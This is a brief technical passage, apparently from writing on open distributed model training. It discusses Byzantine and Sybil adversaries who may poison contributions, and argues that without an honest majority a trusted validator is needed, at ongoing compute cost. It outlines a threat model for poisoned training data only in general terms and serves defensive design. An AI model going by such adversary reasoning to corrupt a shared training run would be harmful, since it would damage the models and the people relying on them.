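Open participation justifies assuming Byzantine adversaries that know the model, see other contributions and coordinate. Assuming an honest majority as well may be too optimistic. Without registration, one person can join under many names, so the number of adversaries depends on how many machines or identities they can afford. A project that cannot assume an honest majority needs a trusted validator that tests contributions on its own data, and it has to pay for that extra computing throughout training.
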